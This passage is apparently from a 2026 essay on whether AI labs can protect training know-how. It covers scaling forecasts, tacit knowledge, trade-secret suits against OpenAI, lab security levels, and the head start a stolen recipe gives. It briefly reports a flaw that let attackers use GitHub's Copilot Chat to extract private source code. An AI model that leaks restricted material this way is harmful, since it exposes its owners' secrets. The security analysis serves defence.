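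The largest run trained a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) published a performance forecast made from runs 300 times smaller. The team called the forecast a lower bound because it meant to keep improving the model during the run. That makes it a weaker test than Delphi's, but the team still committed to a specific number. Pretraining ended on November 5, nearly four weeks ahead of the announced date.

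The choice of training data has become more systematic too. For a recent large run, Marin sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality. It then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that estimates benchmark scores from each group's share of the mixture (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Anyone can download the code and the results of the small runs.

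A forecast also helps catch faults. Hugging Face noticed SmolLM3's shared random seed only after a trillion tokens of training, when the model scored worse than its predecessor had. A published loss curve from a healthy run would have given the team a baseline from the first day.

### Microsoft's hill-climbing machine

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report, describes model building as a loop that a company can repeat. Microsoft keeps a "ladder" of models of increasing size, and the number of layers determines nearly everything else about each model. The width, for instance, is always 256/3 times the number of layers, so a 12-layer model is 1,024 units wide and a 78-layer model is 6,656 units wide. Researchers test a proposed change at several sizes, and if it holds up, it becomes part of the baseline for the next test.

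They measure a change by its efficiency gain, which is how many times as much computation the old recipe would need to match the new result. In the invented example, suppose a new design reaches 2.732 with the third run's budget, where the old recipe reached 2.762. The old recipe would need about 27 percent more computation to match the new design, so the gain is 1.27.

Microsoft used the measure to decide whether to put a mixture of experts in every layer or every other layer. One version of the every-layer design was slightly better per unit of computation (a gain of 1.03) but much worse per hour of training (0.82), so Microsoft chose every other layer. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model has a layout very similar to the one Microsoft rejected. Both choices may be right, because the two teams had different software and very different numbers of chips. A rival could copy Microsoft's method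 from the report, but would have to run the ladder on its own machines to get results that apply to them.

Microsoft puts MAI-Thinking-1 among the strongest models of similar size for science and coding, but it is the first model from this process, so nobody can yet judge how reliably the results can be repeated. The ladder can also only sort good ideas from bad ones, and somebody still has to propose them.

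### Agents that do expert work

AI agents can now do some of the specialist work needed to carry out an idea. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number, and the public record for factoring the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with the company's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with Claude.

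The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used idle machines. Moving a program to different chips took Argonne's engineers months, and a thief with the wrong hardware would face the same kind of work. But the agents had a published method and a result that anyone can check by multiplication, and employees of two AI companies chose the target.

Agents can also recover source code from a finished program. Volunteers used to spend years doing this for a single video game. By October 2026, hobbyists with AI tools were doing it so quickly that the site decomp.dev announced its closure, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work (404 Media, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...*, October 2026). The task suits agents because they can automatically compare their version with the original (TechSpot, *Decompilation on Steroids*, October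 2026).

This partly weakens Naur's claim that a program dies with its team. An agent that reproduces a game has recovered instructions that work, but it may not know why the programmers chose them or how best to extend the game. It can manage without that understanding because it can compare its version with the original. A thief's agents could check a repeat of a stolen training run in a similar way, since the stolen logs would give the loss at every step. For a new design, they would have only small experiments and a forecast to compare against.

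### Writing down what experts do

Experts who can't state their rules still leave examples of their work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can find the rules in those examples. It uses online mathematics lessons in which a primary school student made a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given.

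Earlier researchers interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the lessons to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write out how the experts thought. They then recruited 500 people who had never tutored mathematics, gave most of them one of several guides, and asked them to respond to new student mistakes. They analyzed replies from the 456 who followed the instructions and passed an attention check. GPT-4o scored each reply out of ten for how useful and how caring it was.

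| Guidance the novices received | Average shortfall against experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the lessons | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written from the lessons | −0.09 |

With the last guide, novices scored about as well as the experts. That guide, which told tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, beat the experts' own guide mainly on tone. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. When GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, general teaching tips from two university web pages did as well overall as GPT-4o's own guide, though they scored lower on usefulness. Guides written by Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, didn't help at all.

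The study shows that a model can extract some unstated habits from a record of expert work, but those habits were simple. AI labs keep far richer records, including logs of every experiment and the discussions around them. Someone who stole those records could ask a strong model what the lab's best engineers tend to do when a run goes wrong. The model might do well on learning rates, where the lab has thousands of examples, and badly on full-size runs, where the lab has perhaps a dozen.

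### New scale, new faults

Each move to a larger scale or different chips creates know-how that nobody has written down yet. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin moved its software from Google's chips to Nvidia's, and Dial worried most about problems the team didn't know existed. He ran the new machines as hard as possible in the month before launch and looked through many plots by hand for anything unexpected.

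He found several faults that way. In about one run in ten, the size of the output layer collapsed roughly once every 10,000 steps because of an error in a calculation spread across chips. A well-chosen learning rate hid another fault. With Hyperball applied to the input embeddings, the largest gradient spike was about 6 times the typical size, which looked fine. The spike grew to 60 times the typical size when the embeddings' learning rate was raised by 20 percent, and to 700 times when it was raised by 40 percent. Dial took the embeddings out of Hyperball before the run began.

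Both fixes are now public, so the next team can copy them. Dial's habit of looking for problems is also easy to write down, but noticing which of several hundred plots looks odd takes practice. Marin still needed its experts even with its procedures. Hall gives Dial much of the credit for the quiet run and writes that "our loss curves would not be nearly so boring, nor so good" without him.

Post-training is less routine. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) compares it to a hedge maze with dead ends and ambiguous signals. The Marin team trained more than 100 variants of Snowball. The released version descends from a chain of 14 models, most of which got worse on at least some tests. Feuer also writes that open reinforcement learning software is immature compared with what frontier labs use, and that little good training data is public.

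Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, which are some months behind the best private models. Much of the gap may be due to Snowball using less computation. In a comparison that adjusted for computation, Snowball had the best average rank in its class, but its lead was not statistically significant, and Feuer calls the comparison method immature.

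Public scaling laws may also miss ideas that help only in very large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A team that tested it only at the size of Delphi's small runs might drop it. Teams can also make the opposite mistake, since Microsoft warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as models grow. Labs that can afford large tests therefore learn things that teams limited to small ones can't.

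Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated from its active parameters and tokens, and Microsoft's main pretraining run used about 6 × 10²⁴. Leading labs don't publish how much computation their runs use. A forecast is also limited to the recipe behind it. Delphi could predict how its own recipe would perform with 300 times the computation, but not how a better recipe would perform.

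### Choosing between ideas

If agents can carry out the procedures for testing ideas, the remaining skill is choosing which ideas are worth testing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well AI models make that choice. It asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs for AI safety research and compared their picks with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human judges and 50 percent for random guessing.

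In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance and one below it, although models had improved greatly at mathematics and programming since the original test.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score within about 5 points of 50 percent, so 60 percent is only modest evidence of skill, and the differences between models mean little. The gap between the models and human judges is more convincing. But the proposals concerned safety research, where experts often disagree about what good work is. Success is easier to measure in pretraining, and a model that proposes poor pretraining ideas can make up for it by testing many more of them, if the lab has enough chips.

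### Do language models have tacit knowledge?

Some philosophers would say the skill is already inside the models. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't written anywhere in it but some internal structure corresponding to the rule causes its behavior. Right answers alone don't meet this definition. For example, a network that tells cats from dogs might be using ears or pupils. Testing it on unusual animals, such as a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils, could show which rule fits its answers, but not what inside the network produces them.

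Davies thought that neural networks could not meet this standard. Budding argues that modern language models can, citing an experiment in which researchers edited a model's link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, replacing Paris with Berlin. The model then also described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so the edit had affected more than one memorized sentence. Budding calls this evidence preliminary and acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether such a structure counts as "knowledge", since a system might follow a rule without the concepts needed to understand it.

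Collins's scheme leads to a more skeptical answer. If the deepest tacit knowledge belongs to a society, a machine could acquire it only by taking part in that society. Chuma and colleagues say that the computer memory they propose as a model of tacit knowledge lacks this deepest kind.

The two sides mean different things by "tacit", and an AI lab can leave the question open. Rival labs already share the knowledge that Collins has in mind. A lab would want to know whether its models can make the choices that its engineers make but cannot explain, and a philosophical definition will not answer that.

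### When the skill sits in the lab's own models

Chuma and colleagues describe how this has already happened in mathematics. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a trained network proposes steps and a proof checker verifies them. The sense of which steps are promising remains in the network's weights, where nobody can read it. On their account, the checker has moved the tacit part without removing it. (Two of the four work for a company that sells a version of the memory they propose, but this point doesn't depend on it.)

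If an AI lab trained a model on its own experiments, logs and discussions, some of its engineers' judgment could end up in the weights in the same way. Polanyi took comfort in thinking that no government could seize a skill that existed only in researchers. Skill held in weights would still be impossible to write down as instructions, but it would be stored in a file that someone could copy in a day, while a new recruit takes years to learn the same skill. They could also run thousands of copies at once.

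The advantage from the skill would depend on who could use the model. If a company sells access to the agent that does its engineering, its rivals can use the same agent, much as physicists in Moscow and Glasgow shared the language of science. A model that the lab keeps for itself, trained on failures nobody else has seen, would be more like a team that had completed difficult runs together, except that the lab wouldn't lose the skill through resignations.

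The staff might also lose some of their skill. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, after a few months of routine help from AI, found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. In another study, programmers who learned a new software library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it unaided. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that some people who obtain mathematical results from AI can't answer questions or give talks about them.

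A lab could end up in the same position, with a training recipe that works and nobody who can explain why. That would matter little as long as its models gave good advice. When it trained at a new scale, the lab would need people who could tell when the advice was wrong, but its staff would have had less practice than the engineers who trained earlier models by hand.

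## Can documents be protected when skills leave with people?

Most of a lab's judgment still belongs to its staff, and staff can resign. This fact underlies a common argument against spending much on document security:

1. People hold the know-how that makes a lab good.
2. Those people may leave and use their general skill for a new employer.
3. Security measures and the law can protect only what somebody can identify, such as a file or a named technique.
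4. Locking up documents therefore protects little.

Each of the three premises is true of some know-how and false of the rest.

### What a leaver can carry

The insights that leave a lab most easily are often explicit rather than tacit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 security and AI experts in 2025, and one theme of the discussions was that an insight is an idea someone might share in a 30-minute call.

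The listener on such a call has to know the field but doesn't need an apprenticeship. If a former employee passes on an insight like this, the leak shows that short secrets are hard to keep, not that the lab's knowledge was unwritten.

Employees take their skills with them when they leave, but they can take large codebases, exact data mixes and experiment logs only by copying them, which a lab can block or record.

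The argument that skills leave with people applies best to practiced judgment. People take it with them when they move, although those who move alone tend to lose some of what they could do with their old colleagues.

### Why a lab can't forbid the move

In many places, employers can ask staff to sign non-compete agreements, promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, treats such agreements as void. The state strengthened its ban in January 2024, as litigator Sarah Tishler explains in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Employees can now sue over these clauses, the ban covers agreements signed in other states, and employers had to tell staff that existing clauses were void.

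An employer without a non-compete agreement might argue that the employee will inevitably disclose its secrets in the new job. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted this argument from PepsiCo and upheld an order that kept one of its managers out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months. A California appeals court rejected the argument in 2002, in a dispute between two lock makers, because accepting it would create a non-compete agreement after the fact. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a judge put conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because of what the person knows.

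Even a delay would be valuable in AI, because research know-how goes out of date quickly. A California lab can get that delay only by persuading people to stay.

Trade-secret suits are one of the few tools left. Companies filed 1,552 in federal courts in 2025, the most since the Defend Trade Secrets Act took effect in 2016. Tishler cites a study in which the link between California's ban on non-competes and trade-secret suits faded once the researchers accounted for state population, although lawyers widely assume that the ban drives such suits there.

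### The line between a secret and a skill

An employer can own a secret but not an employee's general skill. In 2020, Apple won a case on this point against Hooked Media, a startup that had sued after Apple hired some of its staff. The California court thought punishing former employees for using their own knowledge would be "equivalent to retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete".

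Memorizing a secret doesn't turn it into a skill, though. In 2008 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled that a client list could be a trade secret even though the departing employee had taken it only in his memory. By the same reasoning, an engineer who remembers an unpublished formula for the learning rate and gives it to a new employer may be as liable as one who copied it. The old employer would have a harder time proving it, because remembering a formula leaves no download record.

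Knowledge from failed experiments is harder to classify as either a trade secret or general skill. Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most US states have adopted, the knowledge that a process does not work can be a trade secret, since it may have cost a lot of money to learn. But an engineer who has watched an optimizer fail at full scale can't forget it. At the next lab they will never suggest that optimizer, and observers won't be able to distinguish this from good judgment.

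Employees who leave a company can keep using their practiced judgment. A company that sues to protect a secret has to tell the court what the secret is, and nobody can describe an engineer's sense that a loss curve looks wrong precisely enough for a judge to forbid its use.

### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and nearly all went to OpenAI. xAI sued the engineer Xuechen Li in August and OpenAI in September.

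xAI had evidence of copying, which Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes. One engineer, who later lost his job offer from OpenAI, had reportedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account. xAI accused another of copying files that included a recording of Musk discussing the company's plans. Two more admitted keeping work chats on their own devices. One person tried to open an xAI document about data centers after starting at OpenAI, and failed.

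Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She thought xAI might have a claim against a couple of the former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant. xAI had given no facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the copying or that the new hires used the material there. Possessing a secret does not by itself break the law; otherwise, a company would be at risk whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files from an old job. In March, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin refused to pause the case for six months while xAI looked for more evidence.

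xAI's revised complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It alleged that he had disclosed xAI's reinforcement learning and post-training methods for its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed this version on June 15 and did not allow another. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, she considered questions about past projects a routine part of hiring.

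Tishler identifies two gaps in xAI's case. First, xAI had to show that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing trade secrets. It relied on the claim that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but the engineers could have thought the word referred to his promise to keep the recruitment process private. Second, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received what Li presented. Lin held that a company has to do something active to acquire a secret, so hearing one from a candidate who volunteers it is not enough.

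OpenAI maintains that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). Li has denied wrongdoing, and xAI's separate suit against him was still active in June.

These are one trial judge's rulings on what a company must allege for its case to go ahead, so other courts may decide differently. If they agree with Lin, a lab can sue the engineer who took its files but usually can't sue the rival that hired the engineer, unless the rival asked for or used the secrets.

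xAI would also have had trouble proving that OpenAI used its trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the court never reached that question because Lin dismissed the case early. The finished model might show no sign of a borrowed method, so xAI would probably have needed OpenAI's internal code and logs. Losing can also be expensive. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1.04 million of its legal fees.

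### Apple's evidence

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, over hardware rather than model training, and its complaint includes much of what xAI's lacked. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, a former engineer, kept a company laptop, used a login fault to reach shared folders after he left, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. It also alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told job candidates to bring actual parts to their interviews. If Apple can prove this, OpenAI did more than hear what Apple's former employees told it.

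The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that OpenAI is not aware of any evidence that the complaint has merit, and that the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection. In October, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over details of its employees' devices and its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). OpenAI has also accused one of its former employees of taking confidential files to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

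Apple's strongest allegations involve things such as a laptop, a set of files and a logic board. A company can trace these only if it has restricted its files and recorded who opened them. The case therefore doesn't help a lab whose former researcher took nothing but remembers how to train a model.

### Guarding the people

Since the law does little about conversation, a lab may try to control who talks to whom. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal an insight, six of which they added because insights, unlike model weights, can pass from person to person in words or pictures. One of the six is the risk from former employees. Another is elicitation, in which someone draws out details through friendly conversation without the researcher noticing. Conferences are good places for this because people go there to talk about their work.

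The experts consulted consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as their top concern. They thought even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit a former employee. These are informed guesses, not counts of actual thefts. Only one of the 20 experts had a background in AI research, while three specialized in human intelligence attacks.

The five security levels add more and more rules for staff.

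| Level | Attackers it should stop | New measures aimed at staff | Cost to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements that mention research insights | Minimal |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | Security training, exit procedures, sharing only with teams that need to know | Minimal |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Background checks, monitoring for unusual behavior, spot checks | Noticeable |
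| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of relationships that could create a risk, review of publications, searches on leaving secure areas | Changes how the whole organization works |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, no access to more than one top compartment, possibly living on site | Severe |

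Compartments, which separate research into areas that different people may see, limit what any one departing or planted employee can take. They also make it harder for researchers to share findings, most clearly at level 5, the top level. In an invented example, a company researcher wants to know how a secret recipe depends on the training data. She could once have got the answer in a chat message, but at level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who have no clearance for technical content, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her area on removable media under a two-person rule.

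Compartmentalization also slows the growth of team knowledge, because specialists in different compartments can't work through a failing run together. A researcher who has seen only one compartment is less useful to a rival, but probably also less useful to the lab. The experts largely agreed that strict measures had serious drawbacks, but disagreed about whether the protection justified them.

The measures work better against spies than when researchers resign. Searches, travel rules and monitoring end when an employee leaves, and the lab then has little more than a signed agreement. None of the five levels includes anything meant to persuade researchers to stay, such as better pay or more chips for their experiments.

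### Whether to write know-how down

A lab can reduce its dependence on individuals by having them write down what they know. The lab can then train replacements, which the makers of Fogbank struggled to do with few records and almost no experienced staff. A written technique is also easier to identify as a secret in court, but someone can steal the file.

A simple comparison shows when writing is worth the risk. Let d be the chance that the expert leaves in a given year, and L the cost to the lab of losing the know-how. Let t be the chance that someone steals the document in that year, and G the damage if they do. Ignoring the cost of the writing itself, the lab should write the know-how down if

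d × L > t × G

The expert may also take the know-how to a rival, but that can happen whether or not a document exists, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a 20 percent chance each year of losing $10 million because unwritten know-how leaves with staff. If it writes the know-how down, it instead has a 5 percent chance each year of losing $50 million to theft. The expected loss is $2 million a year if the know-how stays unwritten and $2.5 million if it is written down, so the lab should leave it unwritten. If better access controls cut the chance of theft to 2 percent, the expected loss from writing it down falls to $1 million, and the lab should write it down.

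The answer depends on the kind of know-how. Colleagues will remember a very short insight after its inventor leaves, so the lab gains little from a document explaining it, while a thief might gain a great deal. Losing the instructions for keeping a run going on the lab's own chips would hurt the lab more, and a thief with different hardware could do less with them.

An AI assistant that can read all of a lab's code and documents can teach a newcomer quickly, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it may also reveal a restricted technique to someone who has no right to see it. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, that let attackers extract source code from private repositories.

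### What locking the documents achieves

Access controls therefore keep thieves out and also make it safer to write things down. Contrary to the argument against document security, this makes a lab less vulnerable to resignations.

Protecting documents keeps departing employees from taking the exact settings with them, so the new employer has to work them out again. If the old lab goes to court, its access logs may be the only evidence of who copied what.

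Securing a lab's files pushes rivals toward recruiting its staff, which is slow and hard to hide. xAI could see that eight people had left within a few months, and where most of them had gone. But a lab with poor records might never learn that someone had copied its code.

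## Does tacit knowledge slow a rival who has the written recipe?

Suppose a rival gets past the locks and copies a lab's complete training recipe. The lab may still hope that the rival can't use it in time, for these reasons:

1. Much of the know-how behind a frontier model is tacit.
2. A rival who steals the recipe doesn't get that know-how.
3. The rival can't acquire it cheaply, either by hiring people or by doing training runs of its own.
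4. Getting the recipe to work therefore takes a long time compared with the recipe's useful life.

How far the first three hold depends on the rival. A strong rival has tens of thousands of advanced chips and engineers who have already trained large models. A weak rival has good programmers but only a few hundred chips, and nobody who has completed a large training run.

### What each rival lacks

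The first premise is only partly true. When public teams ran into trouble with training, the solution was usually already published or would have fit on a page. Helen Toner, head of a Georgetown University research center and a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that algorithmic secrets can often be stated in a few sentences. She said a thief could take them from internal documents or a messaging platform (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

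The second premise holds much more for a weak rival than for a strong one. A strong rival's engineers have seen many of the same faults in their own training runs, so they can tell what a line in the stolen code is for.

Any rival that can pay can hire researchers, and Toner says they frequently carry secrets to new employers and countries in their heads. Learning by doing is expensive. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who estimate the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A strong rival will spend that kind of money anyway, because it needs the experiments for its own next model, but a weak rival can't.

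A lab shouldn't take much comfort if a thief can't use a stolen insight, though, because the thief may sell it to someone who can, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note.

### What a recipe is worth in months

The fourth premise needs numbers. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given performance every T months across the field, and a stolen recipe cuts the rival's computation by a factor of m. The recipe is then worth log₂(m) halvings, each of which would have taken the field T months. If the rival needs D months to make the recipe work, its absorption delay, then

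head start = T × log₂(m) − D

With a halving time of T = 8 months and m = 4, the recipe is worth two halvings, or 16 months, so a six-month delay leaves a gain of 10 months. With T = 3 months, the same recipe is worth only 6 months, and the delay cancels the gain.

The delay should be shorter for a small change. *Olmo Hybrid* used a new architecture that saved 35 to 49 percent of the training tokens. That makes m about 1.5 to 2, so the change is worth 5 to 8 months at T = 8. A six-month delay would use up most of that, but a strong team could probably adopt one such change in weeks. Six months is more plausible for an entire training pipeline.

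The pace of public progress matters more to a weak rival than to a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong rival already has good methods, so the recipe improves them only twofold (m = 2), but it can absorb the recipe in two months. A weak rival starts far behind, so it gains eightfold (m = 8) but needs 18 months. If public methods take eight months to improve twofold (T = 8), both rivals end up with a six-month head start. If they take 3.6 months (T = 3.6), the strong rival still gains about a month and a half, but the weak one ends up seven months worse off than if it had waited for public methods to improve.

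### How fast the field is moving

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, measured on Wikipedia text and an older standard collection of English. The paper fits a scaling law in which each parameter and each training token counts for more every year, then calculates how quickly this multiplies the effect of a fixed amount of computation. Its central estimate is that the effect doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pretraining, and the data end before the first reasoning models.

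Newer estimates put progress at a faster rate, but with less certainty. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, which means it halves every 3.6 months. The 80 percent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, and the author says the guess might change from day to day. Such estimates may be too high. One of the author's earlier papers assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any moment, and a critic has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

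A rival trying to match an existing model is in an easier position than a lab at the frontier. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tracks, for each score on a widely used index of model ability, the least computation anyone had used to reach it between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell 16-fold a year by the median and about 60-fold by a weighted average, but the results for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The author's overall guess for the next year was a fall of about 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

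| Estimate | T, in months | Value of a recipe with m = 4 | After a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 14 | 28 | 22 |
| Ho and colleagues, central (rounded) | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Catch-up, median | 2.9 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 2 | 4 | −2 |

A rival who lacks the know-how loses a little over a third of the recipe's value on the central estimate for 2012 to 2023, and more than four fifths on Epoch AI's best guess for recent years.

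Progress may have sped up again in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with that company's own falling curve (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

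Neither curve gives a value for T, because a lab can lower its loss with more computation or better methods. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for OpenAI's jump, which is that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of chips within a few months.

The same data suggest that recipes for different stages of training may lose value at different rates. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. If so, an old pretraining recipe kept its value far longer than an old post-training recipe. But OpenAI may also have used better pretraining methods to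 make equally strong models more cheaply, which a loss curve wouldn't show.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that later methods replace the stolen recipe, but sometimes they build on it. For example, labs still use the transformer, which dates from 2017. If a thief can combine the recipe with later published work, the thief keeps part of the advantage even after a long delay.

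In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested a set of well-known changes to language models, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in computation, but the real saving was 7.9-fold. Because improvements add up only partly, a strong rival with good methods of its own will get less from a stolen recipe than the original lab did.

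The factor m also depends on how much computation the rival has. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Most other changes saved about the same proportion of computation at every size tested. The experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models.

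Davidson gives an invented example of how a lab could overstate m for a thief. A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its methods from the year before would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the gain looks like a factor of about 3. With a third of the computation the company used, the gain might be a factor of only 2.5. A rival limited to that smaller amount would gain about 11 months at T = 8 instead of 13.

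The calculation counts arithmetic operations, but a company pays for chips and time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and the work is spread across more of them. If they succeed, outsiders see the company training bigger models but see no algorithmic progress. Much of a lab's unwritten skill lies in this kind of engineering. A rival whose chips are busy only a third of the time needs three times as many chips to run the same recipe in the same time as a lab whose chips are always busy.

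Two other omissions make the delay look worse than it is. A rival can keep training with its old methods during the six months it spends testing the new ones. It could also check its run against the stolen logs, much as Marin checks its runs against its Delphi forecasts.

### How quickly DeepSeek, xAI and Moonshot caught up

Nobody has publicly tracked how long a company took to get a rival's recipe working after obtaining it, so D has not been measured directly. Outsiders can only measure how long companies took to match a leading model with whatever they had.

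DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, came within a point and a half of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, on the combined benchmark score in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 followed a month later, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek has not kept up that pace. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

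xAI started in 2023 and released Grok 4 in July 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, scored 147.3. But Epoch AI's rough estimates put the training of Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about seven and a half times as many as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored 150. Catching up by spending that much more computation is what one would expect of a company with plenty of chips and weaker methods.

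Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, slightly above Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that its training run took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than an eightieth of Grok 4's. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, above the eight-month-old GPT-5 and below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro. In July the company released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks" (Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). But government testers found its hacking ability significantly below that of the newest frontier models (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

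Anthropic may be an example of a longer delay. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If large-scale reasoning training caused both changes, a lab with excellent staff needed about a year to get the full benefit of a widely known idea. But the data are sparse, and many people credit Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents instead.

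### The gap at the end of 2026

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and several groups measure how far they trail the leading closed models.

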